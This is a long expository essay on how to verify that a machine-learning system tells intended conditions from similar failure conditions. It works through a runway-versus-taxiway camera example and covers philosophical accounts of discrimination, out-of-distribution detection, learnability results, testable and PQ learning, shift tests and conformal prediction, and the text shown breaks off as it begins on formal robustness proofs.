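# How to verify that an AI system tells its intended conditions from similar conditions where it fails

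## What it means to tell one condition from another

Engineers train a machine-learning system on examples until it responds to them correctly. They then use it in situations the examples didn't cover, some of which look much like the examples but call for a different response. A system that responds to these situations as it did to the examples will still do well as long as they are rare. Counting correct answers is therefore a poor way to verify the system, and a better test must show that its response would change when the situation calls for a different one.

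An *intended condition*, x, is a kind of situation that the designers want the system to handle. A *nearby failure condition*, y, resembles x, but the system's usual response is wrong in it. *Discrimination* means responding to x as x and to y as y. The word has its perceptual sense here, not the sense of unfair treatment. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is approved to operate, and a *safety case* is the argument, based on evidence, that it is acceptably safe in those conditions. A safety case often has to support a claim of discrimination.

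For example, a hypothetical aircraft carries a camera and a neural network that reports "runway" when a runway lies ahead. A taxiway, a paved strip on which aircraft drive to and from the terminal, runs alongside the runway. The runway is x and the taxiway is y. The system must report "runway" for x but not for y, where it should raise an alarm by reporting "taxiway".

### Why accuracy hides the failure

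Suppose the aircraft make 10,000 approaches, 10 of them towards the taxiway. A network that always reports "runway" is right 9,990 times, an accuracy of 99.9%, but it misses all 10 approaches towards the taxiway.

A second network is right on 99% of runways and 95% of taxiways. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10 taxiways and raises about 100 false alarms, so it is right 9,899.6 times and its accuracy is 99.0%. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy would mean picking the one that can never catch the error. However, only 9.5 of the second network's roughly 109 alarms are true, or about 9%, so a crew would get about ten false warnings for each real one.

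Two rates separate the network from the traffic. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of y cases that the system treats as x, and the *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of x cases that it treats as y or refuses. If π is the share of y among all cases, then

accuracy = 1 − πm − (1 − π)f

share of alarms that are true = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

If both networks were moved to an airport where the strips look the same but one approach in ten heads for the taxiway, the second network would still have m = 5% and f = 1%, but 91% of its alarms would now be true. The first network's accuracy would fall to 90%, though neither network would have changed. Vandenburgh (2023) similarly argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that, for a disease that 2% of patients have, a model that rarely reports it will be reliable even if its output has little or no connection to who is ill.

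### Two conditions for discrimination

Error rates describe a set of trials. The claim that a system *can* tell x from y reaches further, to cases that nobody has tried. Melchior (2020), in *A modal theory of discrimination*, spells the claim out in terms of possible worlds, the philosopher's name for ways things could have been; the nearest ones differ least from how things are. With a system's reports in place of a person's beliefs, his two conditions are these:

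- In the nearest cases where x holds and the method is in use, the method says x. In symbols: x → R(x).
- In the nearest cases where y holds and the method is in use, the method says y. In symbols: y → R(y).

R(x) means "the system reports x", and the arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". The first condition is *adherence*. The second is the strong form of *alternative-sensitivity*, which means responding correctly when one named alternative holds instead of x. Melchior holds that both conditions are necessary, and together sufficient, for telling x from the alternative. They are also symmetric, so a system that can tell runways from taxiways can tell taxiways from runways.

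Melchior writes about people, but the conditions for discrimination don't require a mind. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976), an early source of this way of thinking, ends with the example of an electric-eye door. Goldman observed that we are tempted to say the door "knows" you are coming because it reliably discriminates something in front of it from nothing in front of it. The same door would open for a luggage trolley, so it doesn't tell a person from a trolley. A claim of discrimination therefore has to name the two things being told apart.

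Goldman's best-known case is Henry, who drives past a real barn and correctly calls it a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look identical from the road. Goldman denied that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, because Henry would have called a fake a barn too. On Goldman's account, a person knows something by perception only if there is no relevant situation in which it is false and the person would still believe it. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book, replaced this condition with two conditionals. The person would not believe p if p were false (sensitivity), and would believe p if p were true (adherence). A belief that meets both "tracks the truth". Zhao (2025) notes that sensitivity quickly runs into counterexamples as a test of knowledge. Melchior agrees that it is probably the wrong condition for knowledge,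 but he keeps a modified version for discrimination alone.

The modification is to specify the alternative to p. Nozick's condition concerns what someone would believe if p were false, but it doesn't specify what would be true instead. Melchior imagines a visitor looking at a zebra in a zoo that doesn't disguise its animals. If the zebra were not in the pen, a lion might be, and the visitor would not say "zebra", so the belief is sensitive in Nozick's sense. But the visitor would still say "zebra" if the animal were a mule painted with stripes. Similarly, a landing camera may stay quiet over fields and open water but still mistake a taxiway for a runway.

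### What abstention achieves

Alternative-sensitivity also has a weak form, which requires only that the system not say x when y holds (y → not-R(x)). Melchior shows that meeting it is not enough to tell x from y. A person who has never heard of Lamborghinis may well not call one a Ferrari, and so meet the weak form without being able to tell the two makes apart. *Abstention* (declining to answer or act) also meets the weak form without requiring the system to tell x from y.

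| Behaviour of the landing system | Adherence | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports "runway" | yes | no | no |
| Always silent | no | yes | no |
| "Runway" for runways, silent for taxiways | yes | yes | no |
| Reports the two the wrong way round | no | no | no |
| Right for both | yes | yes | yes |

In practice the third row may be all an operator needs, since a pilot who gets no confirmation can climb away and try again. But it supports a smaller claim than the last row, because silence could come from a taxiway, fog or a dirty lens, and an engineer who sees only the silence cannot tell which one caused it. The second row shows that even a switched-off camera passes the weak form, so nobody should report that form without also reporting adherence.

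The fourth row covers somebody who always gets the two the wrong way round. Melchior grants that this person has some capacity to distinguish them, but not one that yields true beliefs. In a network, swapping the two output labels would repair the fault.

### Why a safe answer can come from a system that cannot discriminate

Philosophers who study knowledge call a belief *safe* if it is true in the nearest cases where one holds it, written R(x) → x. Many of them prefer safety to sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. This conditional goes from the report to the state of the world, whereas Melchior's two go from the state of the world to the report.

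That difference matters a lot when a response is *monotonous*, the same whether x or y holds. In Melchior's example, Anna lives next door to an observer. Her twin sister Hannah lives far away and never visits, and the observer does not know that she exists. In every nearby case where the observer thinks "that is Anna", it is Anna, so the belief is safe. But the observer would mistake Hannah for Anna, so the belief is safe only because Hannah stays away. Similarly, the network that always reports "runway" is right at an airport only if no aircraft there ever lines up with the taxiway.

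Vandenburgh nevertheless makes safety the test. He holds that users of a machine-learning model are in a position to know that an output is correct only if it could not easily have been false. He considers a Covid-19 detector that separates infected from healthy patients but also labels SARS as Covid. Where SARS is very rare, he counts the detector as reliable and safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones, because a patient with Covid could easily have had SARS instead. On Melchior's account, the detector cannot tell Covid from SARS in either setting.

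Vandenburgh suggests that an error counts as nearby when its probability, given the output, passes some threshold. With a threshold of 1% in the landing example, the always-"runway" network is safe at the first airport, where 0.1% of its "runway" reports are false, but unsafe at the second, where 10% are. The network that misses 5% of taxiways is safe at both airports, because only about 0.005% of its "runway" reports are false at the first and 0.6% at the second.

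I think the two accounts address different questions, and a verifier needs both. No system or person could discriminate x from everything that might conceivably imitate it; Vandenburgh points out that a determined hoaxer can fool anyone with a painted mule. It is fair to leave an alternative off the list because it is remote. But remoteness is a fact about the surroundings and needs its own evidence, such as traffic records. It can also end overnight without any change in the system, whereas the ability to discriminate carries over better to new surroundings.

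Philosophers also disagree about which errors are remote. Vandenburgh argues that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to force an error, threaten knowledge only where such attacks are likely enough. In the conference talk *Is AI Safe for Knowledge?*, Pedersen (2026) uses research on adversarial examples to argue that many true beliefs based on AI violate safety.

### Frequencies as evidence

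Melchior argues that a capacity to discriminate is a disposition, which something can have without ever having exercised it. He notes that he can tell Ferraris from Space Shuttles, although he has never seen a Space Shuttle. He therefore objects to a simpler, statistical definition, which counts a system as discriminating if it gets more than, say, 80% of cases right. Under that definition, he would lack the capacity because he has no track record.

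The objection counts against defining discrimination by frequencies, but frequencies can still be evidence of it. Goldman reasons this way about Sam, who knows Judy and her identical twin Trudy. If Sam regularly identifies each correctly, he "apparently" has some way of discriminating between them, even if he could not say which cues he uses. The inference can fail when the trials were easy or few; ten taxiway approaches, for example, can hardly distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 20% one. Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask the wider question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

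Counterfactuals are easier to test for a machine than for a person. Nobody can rerun Sam's morning with Trudy in Judy's place, but an engineer can freeze a network's weights and run it on a thousand real or simulated taxiways. The engineer can then sample what the network would do in other conditions, as far as the simulated taxiways resemble those the aircraft would meet.

On Melchior's account, a test must also hold the method and conditions fixed, because the capacity to discriminate is always relative to them. Somebody may tell Anna from Hannah in sunshine and fail in fog. For the landing system, the method includes the lens, the version of the network and any threshold on its output. Background knowledge matters too. In another of Melchior's cases, an observer sees a woman in Claudia's kitchen and takes her for Claudia because it is Claudia's flat, but identifies her correctly if told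 beforehand that she is either Anna or Lydia. A test that asks a network to choose between "runway" and "taxiway" gives it a similar hint. Passing shows that the network can separate the two when given those options, but it may not be given them in flight.

Melchior relaxes "all" to "most" for telling apart kinds of things rather than individuals. A birdwatcher can still tell blackbirds from martins even if one odd blackbird passes for a martin. Discrimination then comes in degrees, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate are natural ways to measure it.

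### Who decides what is near

Melchior admits that "nearest" is vague. He leaves open how wide a range of cases it covers and whether the system must succeed in all of them or only most. The conditions are stronger if the range is wider, and stronger still if the system must succeed in every case.

Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to judge how similar two conditions are from the data alone, for example by comparing X-ray images pixel by pixel. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, the X-ray could have very different pixels, although hardly anything else in the world would have been different. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical, although a great deal would have to change for this to happen.

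A person has to choose the alternatives. Goldman described two views of that choice. On the first, the circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant. On the second, which attracted him more, the circumstances don't determine this, and speakers tend to pick alternatives that are likely, similar to the actual case, or just mentioned by someone. Test teams tend to choose the same way, so an alternative that nobody brings up will probably be missing from the test set.

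Goldman added two useful constraints. First, an alternative counts against a perceptual belief only if it would produce the same belief through a similar appearance. Oscar, who would mistake a wolf for a dog, can still know that the dachshund in front of him is a dog, because a wolf doesn't look like a dachshund. Second, a full description of an alternative must include the object, its properties, and its distance, orientation and surroundings. "Taxiway" therefore covers many test conditions, such as a wet taxiway at dusk from five kilometres and a dry one at noon from 500 metres.

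### The vocabulary of machine learning

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem in terms of the *distribution* of the data, meaning how often each kind of input occurs with each right answer. *Distribution shift* is any change in that distribution between training and use. The move to the second airport changed only the proportions of runways and taxiways. Snow on the runway is a covariate shift, because it changes how the inputs look but not the right answers. A semantic shift adds a class that was absent from training.

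An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A *detector* is a component that flags inputs on which nobody should trust the system's output. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), the detector computes a score for each image, accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise labels it OOD. A common measure of detectors is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector rates a random case from the failure condition as more suspect than a random case from the intended condition. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on how rare failure cases are, so it can't be used alone to predict how many alarms will be false.

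*Near-OOD* inputs resemble the training data and *far-OOD* inputs do not, but researchers measure resemblance in several ways:

- *Vision Also You Need* goes by closely related classes, especially ones that look alike, such as dogs and wolves.
- *COOkeD* (2025) goes by the type of shift: near-OOD data bring new classes only, and far-OOD data bring a marked change of appearance as well.
- *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts whole datasets into near, mid and far by clustering their distances as CLIP, a model of images and text, measures them.
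- *ClusterMine* (2025) reports that recent work draws the line by meaning or by "empirical difficulty".

The last of these criteria risks being circular, because if "near" means data on which detectors do badly, they will do badly on near-OOD data by definition. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) acknowledges that how far out-of-distribution an image is is inherently hard to define, and uses "near" and "far" only relative to a fixed training set.

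Even benchmarks that test similar conditions may not test conditions that are similar enough. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes a common benchmark in which a system trained on the ten classes of the photo collection CIFAR-10 must reject pictures from a related collection, CIFAR-100. The paper contrasts this with "adjacent" cases, such as the same face with a different expression, where the overlap is far greater. It concludes that existing benchmarks do not sufficiently guarantee safety in applications that involve such cases.

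A nearby failure condition is different from a near-OOD (out-of-distribution) input. The network may confuse taxiways with runways even when the training set is full of correctly labelled taxiways, which makes them in-distribution. A snow-covered runway may be unlike anything in training, but "runway" is still the right answer.

A network can also separate x from y in every available test by relying on a *spurious feature*, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Vandenburgh cites DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who describe a Covid detector that relied partly on the space above the patient's shoulders because the positive and negative X-rays came from different collections. He also describes a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by the water behind the gulls. A tester can expose this by showing the classifier a warbler in front of the same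 water. The gull and warbler pictures then form a *matched pair*, two test cases that differ, as far as possible, only in whether x or y holds.

Goldman had anticipated the worry with a story in which Sam bumps his head and, without noticing, begins to recognise Judy only by a mole over her left eye. Judy happens to grow such a mole that day. Sam can now tell Judy from her twin, Trudy, but Goldman doubted that Sam knows it is Judy when he sees her, because the ability has the wrong kind of origin and would fail if Trudy grew a mole too.

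However, a model can use an irrelevant feature and still answer correctly. Vandenburgh constructs a model that has to report whether a is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input b, either 0 or 1. It computes a + 0.3ab and reports 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. The result depends on b, but the report is correct for every input. Finding b in the calculation would therefore be a reason to test further, but not proof of failure.

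The internal sum is a very small *representation*, meaning the numbers that a network computes from its input and uses to produce its output. Goldman pictured a perceiver similarly, as a two-part mechanism in which the first part turns stimulation into percepts and the second turns percepts into beliefs. Either part can be too coarse. If the second part of the landing system is too coarse, taxiways and runways produce different numbers inside the network but the last step responds to both in the same way, so retraining that step may be enough. If the first part is too coarse, taxiways and runways produce the same numbers, and no later step that uses only those numbers can tell them apart.

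## What learning theory can and cannot guarantee

Engineers often have thousands of examples of the intended condition x and none of a failure condition y, because y is rare or nobody thought of it. Learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can infer from a finite sample, shows which assumptions would still let them build a system that responds correctly to y, and how much data they would need.

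### Learning from x alone

In the usual model, all the training examples come from a distribution D_in, which produces x cases. In use, a share π of the cases comes from another distribution, D_out, which produces y cases. A detector labels each new case "in" or "out". Its *risk* is the share of cases it labels wrongly, πm + (1 − π)f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection *learnable* for a family of pairs (D_in, D_out) if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. The algorithm may use knowledge of the family, but its only information about which pair it faces comes from the training examples.

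Detection is not learnable across all possible pairs of intended and unintended conditions. Suppose fog makes some taxiway images identical to some runway images. The best detector accepts these images if taxiways are rare and rejects them if taxiways are common. The training set contains only runways, so no algorithm can use it to determine which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the AUROC, where the obstacle is that nobody knows which kinds of unintended conditions will occur.

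Fang and colleagues show that ruling out such overlaps is not enough. Even if the two distributions have disjoint *supports*, meaning roughly that no input can come from both, detection is not learnable under conditions that ordinary neural networks usually meet. One condition is that the classifiers have a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, where training and test cases come from the same distribution, a finite VC dimension is normally what makes success possible.

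Fang and colleagues find that, for fully connected networks and disjoint supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^24,000 possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. The definition of learnability only requires the risk to fall eventually, so the theorem guarantees little about any training set that somebody could collect. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detection algorithm to work universally.

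### Which assumptions rescue detection

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by weakening the definition of learnability. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if a number of training examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the family. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs can vary from pair to pair with no upper limit. A project that relies on non-uniform learnability is guaranteed a good detector eventually, but it can't know in advance how much data it will need to collect.

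| Assumption about x and y | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | no | no |
| Supports separated by more than a known gap τ | yes | yes, if the x inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, and the density of x or of y is smooth | yes | yes, if the x inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Disjoint supports, and the x inputs form a convex region | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
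| Disjoint supports, a convex x region, and a density for x | yes | no, in two or more dimensions, even if the region is bounded |

The failure in the top row is nearly total. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule achieves an expected risk below π(1 − π) for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. If taxiways make up 0.1% of approaches, that bound is 0.0999%. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.1%, and no algorithm is guaranteed to reduce that risk by more than a thousandth of its value.

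For example, suppose that each image can be reduced to one number and that the training runways have the numbers 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9. If engineers know only that no image is both a runway and a taxiway, every taxiway could have the number 2.1. A detector that accepts everything from 2.0 to 2.9 would then mistake every taxiway for a runway. A detector that accepts only the three training numbers will reject almost every new runway. More examples don't help, because a taxiway's number could still fall between any two runway numbers.

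Suppose the engineers also know that no taxiway lies within 0.5 of any runway. They can then safely accept everything within 0.5 of a training example, here everything from 1.5 to 3.4. The miss rate is zero, and the false-alarm rate falls as new examples extend the accepted stretch. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner for separated supports applies the same rule in any number of dimensions, accepting every input within distance τ of a training example.

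The more closely y resembles x, the smaller the gap between them and the more x examples the learner needs. If runways occupy a stretch of length 10, covering it takes at least 10 examples when the gap is 0.5 and at least 100 when the gap is 0.05. If each image is described by 20 numbers instead of one, a gap ten times smaller can require 10^20 times as many examples, unless the images occupy only a thin part of that space. When the gap is zero, no number of examples is enough.

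The learner also has to know τ beforehand, and examples of x alone don't show how far away y is. The gap also depends on how engineers measure distance. Garov and Chaudhuri note that supports are often separated in the representation of a suitably trained network. But if the representation doesn't distinguish a runway from a taxiway, the gap in that representation is zero, however different the two photographs look.

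A smoothness assumption can replace the assumption of a gap. The usual form, Hölder continuity, limits how much a density can change over a given distance. If the density of taxiways is smooth and is zero wherever runways occur, it must still be small just beside the runways, so a learner that accepts only small balls around the training examples will accept few taxiways. If the density of runways is smooth instead, the learner can estimate it and accept only the regions where runways are common. Either way, engineers have to know how smooth the density is, which again the training set doesn't establish.

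Even if x is convex, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution of x cases. Convexity means that any point between two x examples is also x, so the learner can accept the smallest convex region that contains its examples. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, x is a disc with nearly all its cases on the rim. Any finite set of rim points spans a polygon, and almost every new rim point falls outside it. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out this case, but a distribution concentrated in a very thin ring near the rim is almost as bad, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions with a density either.

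Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension is enough to make detection learnable when some detector in the class makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a class of detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. They also suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, such as a gap between the intended conditions and the failure conditions, which may be missing when the two are more similar.

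### Using unlabelled data from deployment

Aircraft that already fly with the camera collect images from the places where they use it, although nobody has labelled them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study what such images add. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the deployment data as a whole or accepts and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

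- *Soundness*: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on the deployment distribution is at most ε, plus a term explained below.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Completeness is a weak requirement because an algorithm can meet it and still reject after any change, even a harmless one such as new grass beside the runway. Soundness is a strong requirement because it must hold whatever inputs the deployment distribution contains.

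The extra term comes from λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in the class achieves. If one classifier is right everywhere, λ is 0. Otherwise, the certified error includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their proof compares two deployments whose inputs look exactly like the training inputs. The right answers follow the training rule in one deployment and are all reversed in the other. Because the inputs match and the algorithm gets no deployment labels, it has to accept in both cases, and its classifier must fail badly in one of them. They call the example contrived, but it shows that an algorithm cannot tell from unlabelled data whether images that look like runways still are runways.

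One of their algorithms uses *moment matching*. A moment is the average of a product of input features, such as brightness times edge length, and its degree is the number of factors.

1. Estimate all moments up to a chosen degree k on the deployment inputs.
2. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the corresponding moment of the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the training labels, and output its sign as the classifier.

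The method works if every possible true rule lies between two low-degree polynomials, one never above it and one never below it, whose average squared difference on the training distribution is small. That squared difference is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the training and deployment moments agree, the two polynomials are also close on the deployment data, and both still approximate the rule there. The general theorem guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε. With d features and polynomials of degree k, the method takes about d^O(k) steps; 100 features already give about 4.6 million products of degree four or less.

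Their other main method uses a *disagreement region*. It suits halfspaces, which are classifiers that divide the inputs by a flat boundary.

1. Use the training data to locate the boundary so precisely that the remaining candidates disagree only in a small region.
2. Count how many deployment inputs fall in that region.
3. Reject if there are too many, and otherwise output any remaining candidate.

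This works well if the boundary passes through the centre of the training data. If the boundary lies far outside the data, all training examples may have the same label, which gives no information about the boundary's direction, and the method can then need exponentially many samples. Klivans and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If both labels appear among the training examples, the algorithm locates the boundary. If only one label appears, it matches moments to check that deployment inputs don't stray far in any direction, and then outputs a validly certified classifier that gives every input that label.

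| Class of classifiers | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | isotropic log-concave, a family that includes the bell curve | polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, if λ = 0 | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, any λ | Gaussian, or uniform on strings of ±1 | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on strings of ±1 | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
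| Decision trees of size s | uniform on strings of ±1 | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

O hides constant factors, and Õ hides logarithmic ones too. All these results assume a tidy distribution of training inputs, which photographs don't have.

For some classes of rules, no fast certification algorithm exists. A rule is monotone if changing a feature from −1 to +1 never changes the answer from yes to no. With d features, certifying monotone rules to within 10% error takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or deployment examples once d is large enough, and the same bound applies to convex regions. With 1,000 features, that would be about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of the same classes takes roughly 2^√d steps, so for large d, certifying a classifier takes far more computation than learning it.

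Later work extends the approach to richer models. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers networks whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the input, and allows training distributions with somewhat heavier tails than the bell curve. Its results are for continuous outputs, not for a choice between labels such as "runway" and "taxiway". *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) handles arbitrary combinations of k halfspaces, and its algorithm tolerates a small amount of shift, θ, instead of rejecting it. The certified error is λ + opt_train + 4√θ + ε, where opt_train is the lowest training error in the class, so tolerating a shift of 0.1% adds 12.6 percentage points to the bound. The running time is polynomial in d for fixed k and ε, but the exponent grows exponentially with 1/ε⁴.

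### Rare conditions slip under the bound

A certified error is an average, so like accuracy, it can look good even when the classifier misses every case of a rare y. If taxiways make up 0.1% of deployment and the certified error is 1%, the classifier can miss every taxiway, get another 0.9% of cases wrong, and still satisfy the certificate. In general, an overall error of at most ε guarantees only that the miss rate on y is at most ε/π, where π is the fraction of deployment cases that are y. When π is smaller than ε, this bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing about the miss rate.

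To guarantee a miss rate of 5% on these taxiways, engineers would need ε = 0.005%. For halfspaces with arbitrary λ, lowering ε from 1% to 0.005% multiplies the exponent in the running time by about 40,000. Under the general bound of 32λ + ε, λ would also have to be below 0.00016%, and nobody can measure λ without deployment labels.

Engineers could avoid this dilution by running the algorithm on a deployment sample containing only pictures of taxiways, so that π = 1. But they must already know that taxiways matter and have pictures of them. The algorithm may also reject such a sample outright, since the sample's inputs differ from the training inputs.

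### Rejecting single inputs

Rejecting a whole deployment is drastic if only a few images are doubtful. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) introduced *PQ learning*, which takes the same kind of data but outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. The classifier abstains on all other inputs. P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of P that the classifier rejects plus the share of Q that it accepts but misclassifies is at most ε. The bound limits abstention only on P, because rejecting every input might be justified when Q is unfamiliar.

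Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for deployment inputs on which the training data leave the answer open.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment inputs as possible. Each training example carries so much weight that one disagreement there costs more than all the disagreements in deployment can gain.
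3. If the new classifier disagrees on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, reject the inputs in dispute and search again. Otherwise stop.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that Rejectron runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the inputs. Suppose the training set contains runways and fields but no taxiways, and the classifier h labels taxiways "runway". Another classifier could match every training label but label taxiways "not runway". Rejectron would find this disagreement and reject the taxiways if they made up more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample. If taxiways made up only 0.1% of the sample and ε were 1%, Rejectron could stop without rejecting any of them.

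Klivans and colleagues show how to turn any PQ learner, which can reject single inputs, into a testable learner, which can reject whole deployments. PQ learning is therefore at least as hard as testable learning. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, for algorithms that must work with any training distribution, an efficient testable learner also yields an efficient PQ learner. If PQ learning of halfspaces is intractable in that setting, as is believed, then so is testable learning of halfspaces. Efficient certificates therefore need assumptions about the training distribution even for very simple classifiers.

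*Reliable* learning gives a guarantee for each input the learner answers, rather than an average over inputs. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses the *version space*, the set of all classifiers in a chosen class that fit the training data perfectly. The learner answers only where all of these classifiers agree. If the true rule belongs to the class, it is one of these classifiers, so every answer is correct, even if the input is rare or training and deployment have no inputs in common.

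Suppose that inputs are points on a line and the class contains only thresholds, with runways below and everything else above. The training runways reach up to 3 and the other objects start at 5, so every threshold between 3 and 5 fits. The learner answers "runway" below 3 and "not runway" above 5, and abstains in between. It therefore abstains on a taxiway at 4, even if one appears only once in a million approaches. But it answers "runway" for a taxiway at 2 instead of abstaining, because the true rule is then not a threshold and the assumption that the class contains the true rule fails. A richer class makes this assumption more likely to hold but shrinks the region where all the fitting rules agree. If the class contains every possible rule, the learner can answer only for inputs that were in the training set.

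Balcan and colleagues prove that no reliable learner can guarantee more than this learner. Its guarantee on a new distribution depends on a *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how widely classifiers that nearly agree on the training data can disagree in deployment. For flat decision boundaries and smooth, single-peaked distributions, the learner answers most inputs. How to run it efficiently on neural networks is an open question.

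### Testing a batch for harmful shift

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) lists practical obstacles to using Rejectron: it handles only two classes, the number of samples its searches need grows with the square of the training set's size, and nothing stops the disagreeing classifiers from overfitting. The paper's own method, the Detectron, also trains classifiers to disagree, but uses their disagreement to decide whether a deployed model needs attention.

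1. Take a small batch of deployment inputs and train up to five new classifiers to disagree with the deployed model on it, while they still perform as well on the original data.
2. Do the same 100 times with fresh batches from the original distribution.
3. Report a harmful shift if disagreement on the deployment batch exceeds 95% of the results from the original distribution.

If the model's training data determine the right answers for the new inputs, the new classifiers can't disagree on those inputs without doing worse on the old ones. With batches of only ten tissue images from a hospital outside the training set, the Detectron detected a shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of a standard photo collection with subtle differences, it detected the shift in 37% of trials with ten images, and its better variant did so in 92%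 with fifty. In every trial, the whole batch came from the changed source.

The test is therefore good at detecting an aircraft's move to an unfamiliar airport, but not an occasional taxiway. If taxiways make up 0.1% of approaches, a batch of 50 has less than a 5% chance of including any. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the test may miss harmful shifts if the model class suits the problem poorly, and that practitioners should not trust its output blindly.

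### Prediction sets and the average they hide

A system can also express doubt by listing several answers. *Conformal prediction* turns any model's output into a list with a guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. In a common version, engineers hold back some labelled examples and score how badly the right answer fits the model's output on each. They then choose a cut-off that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new input, the system lists every answer whose score is below the cut-off. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, whatever that distribution is.

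But the 90% is an average over all inputs. If taxiways make up 0.1% of cases, the lists could contain the right answer for 90.1% of runways and for no taxiways. Barber and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, warn that whole subgroups of patients could get inaccurate predictions in the same way. Requiring 90% coverage at every input would prevent this, but they cite earlier proofs that, for numerical answers, any method that achieves this for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

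*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for any kind of answer. If the probability of any exact input recurring is zero, a method with 90% coverage at every input must include each possible answer, right or wrong, with at least 90% probability. For the landing camera, "runway" and "taxiway" would each have to appear on the list at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of the time the list would include both and fail to tell them apart. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also reaches this limit, by recasting coverage at every input as average coverage over a larger family of distributions.

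Researchers have responded by seeking weaker guarantees. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys methods that improve coverage for particular inputs in experiments but guarantee only average coverage, and others that aim for approximate coverage in local regions. Smoothness helps here, as it does with detection. Barber and colleagues describe methods that approach full conditional coverage as the sample grows, if the answers vary smoothly with the input.

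The impossibility result applies to guarantees for every input at once, so a guarantee for one named condition is still possible. Engineers who have labelled taxiway images can calibrate on those alone, and the 90% guarantee then holds on average over taxiways, however rare they are among the system's inputs. With fewer than nine such images, a 90% list must always include every possible answer. The guarantee covers only taxiways like those in the sample, which may not include wet taxiways at dusk.

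## Formal proofs about a trained network

A trained network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove facts about it regardless of the data it was trained on. A *verifier* is a program that searches for such proofs. The guarantees of learning theory, by contrast, describe what an algorithm will learn from a sample of data.

Most of these proofs establish *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. A network f is locally robust at an input u, with radius ε, if

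f(v) = f(u) for every input v with ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε.

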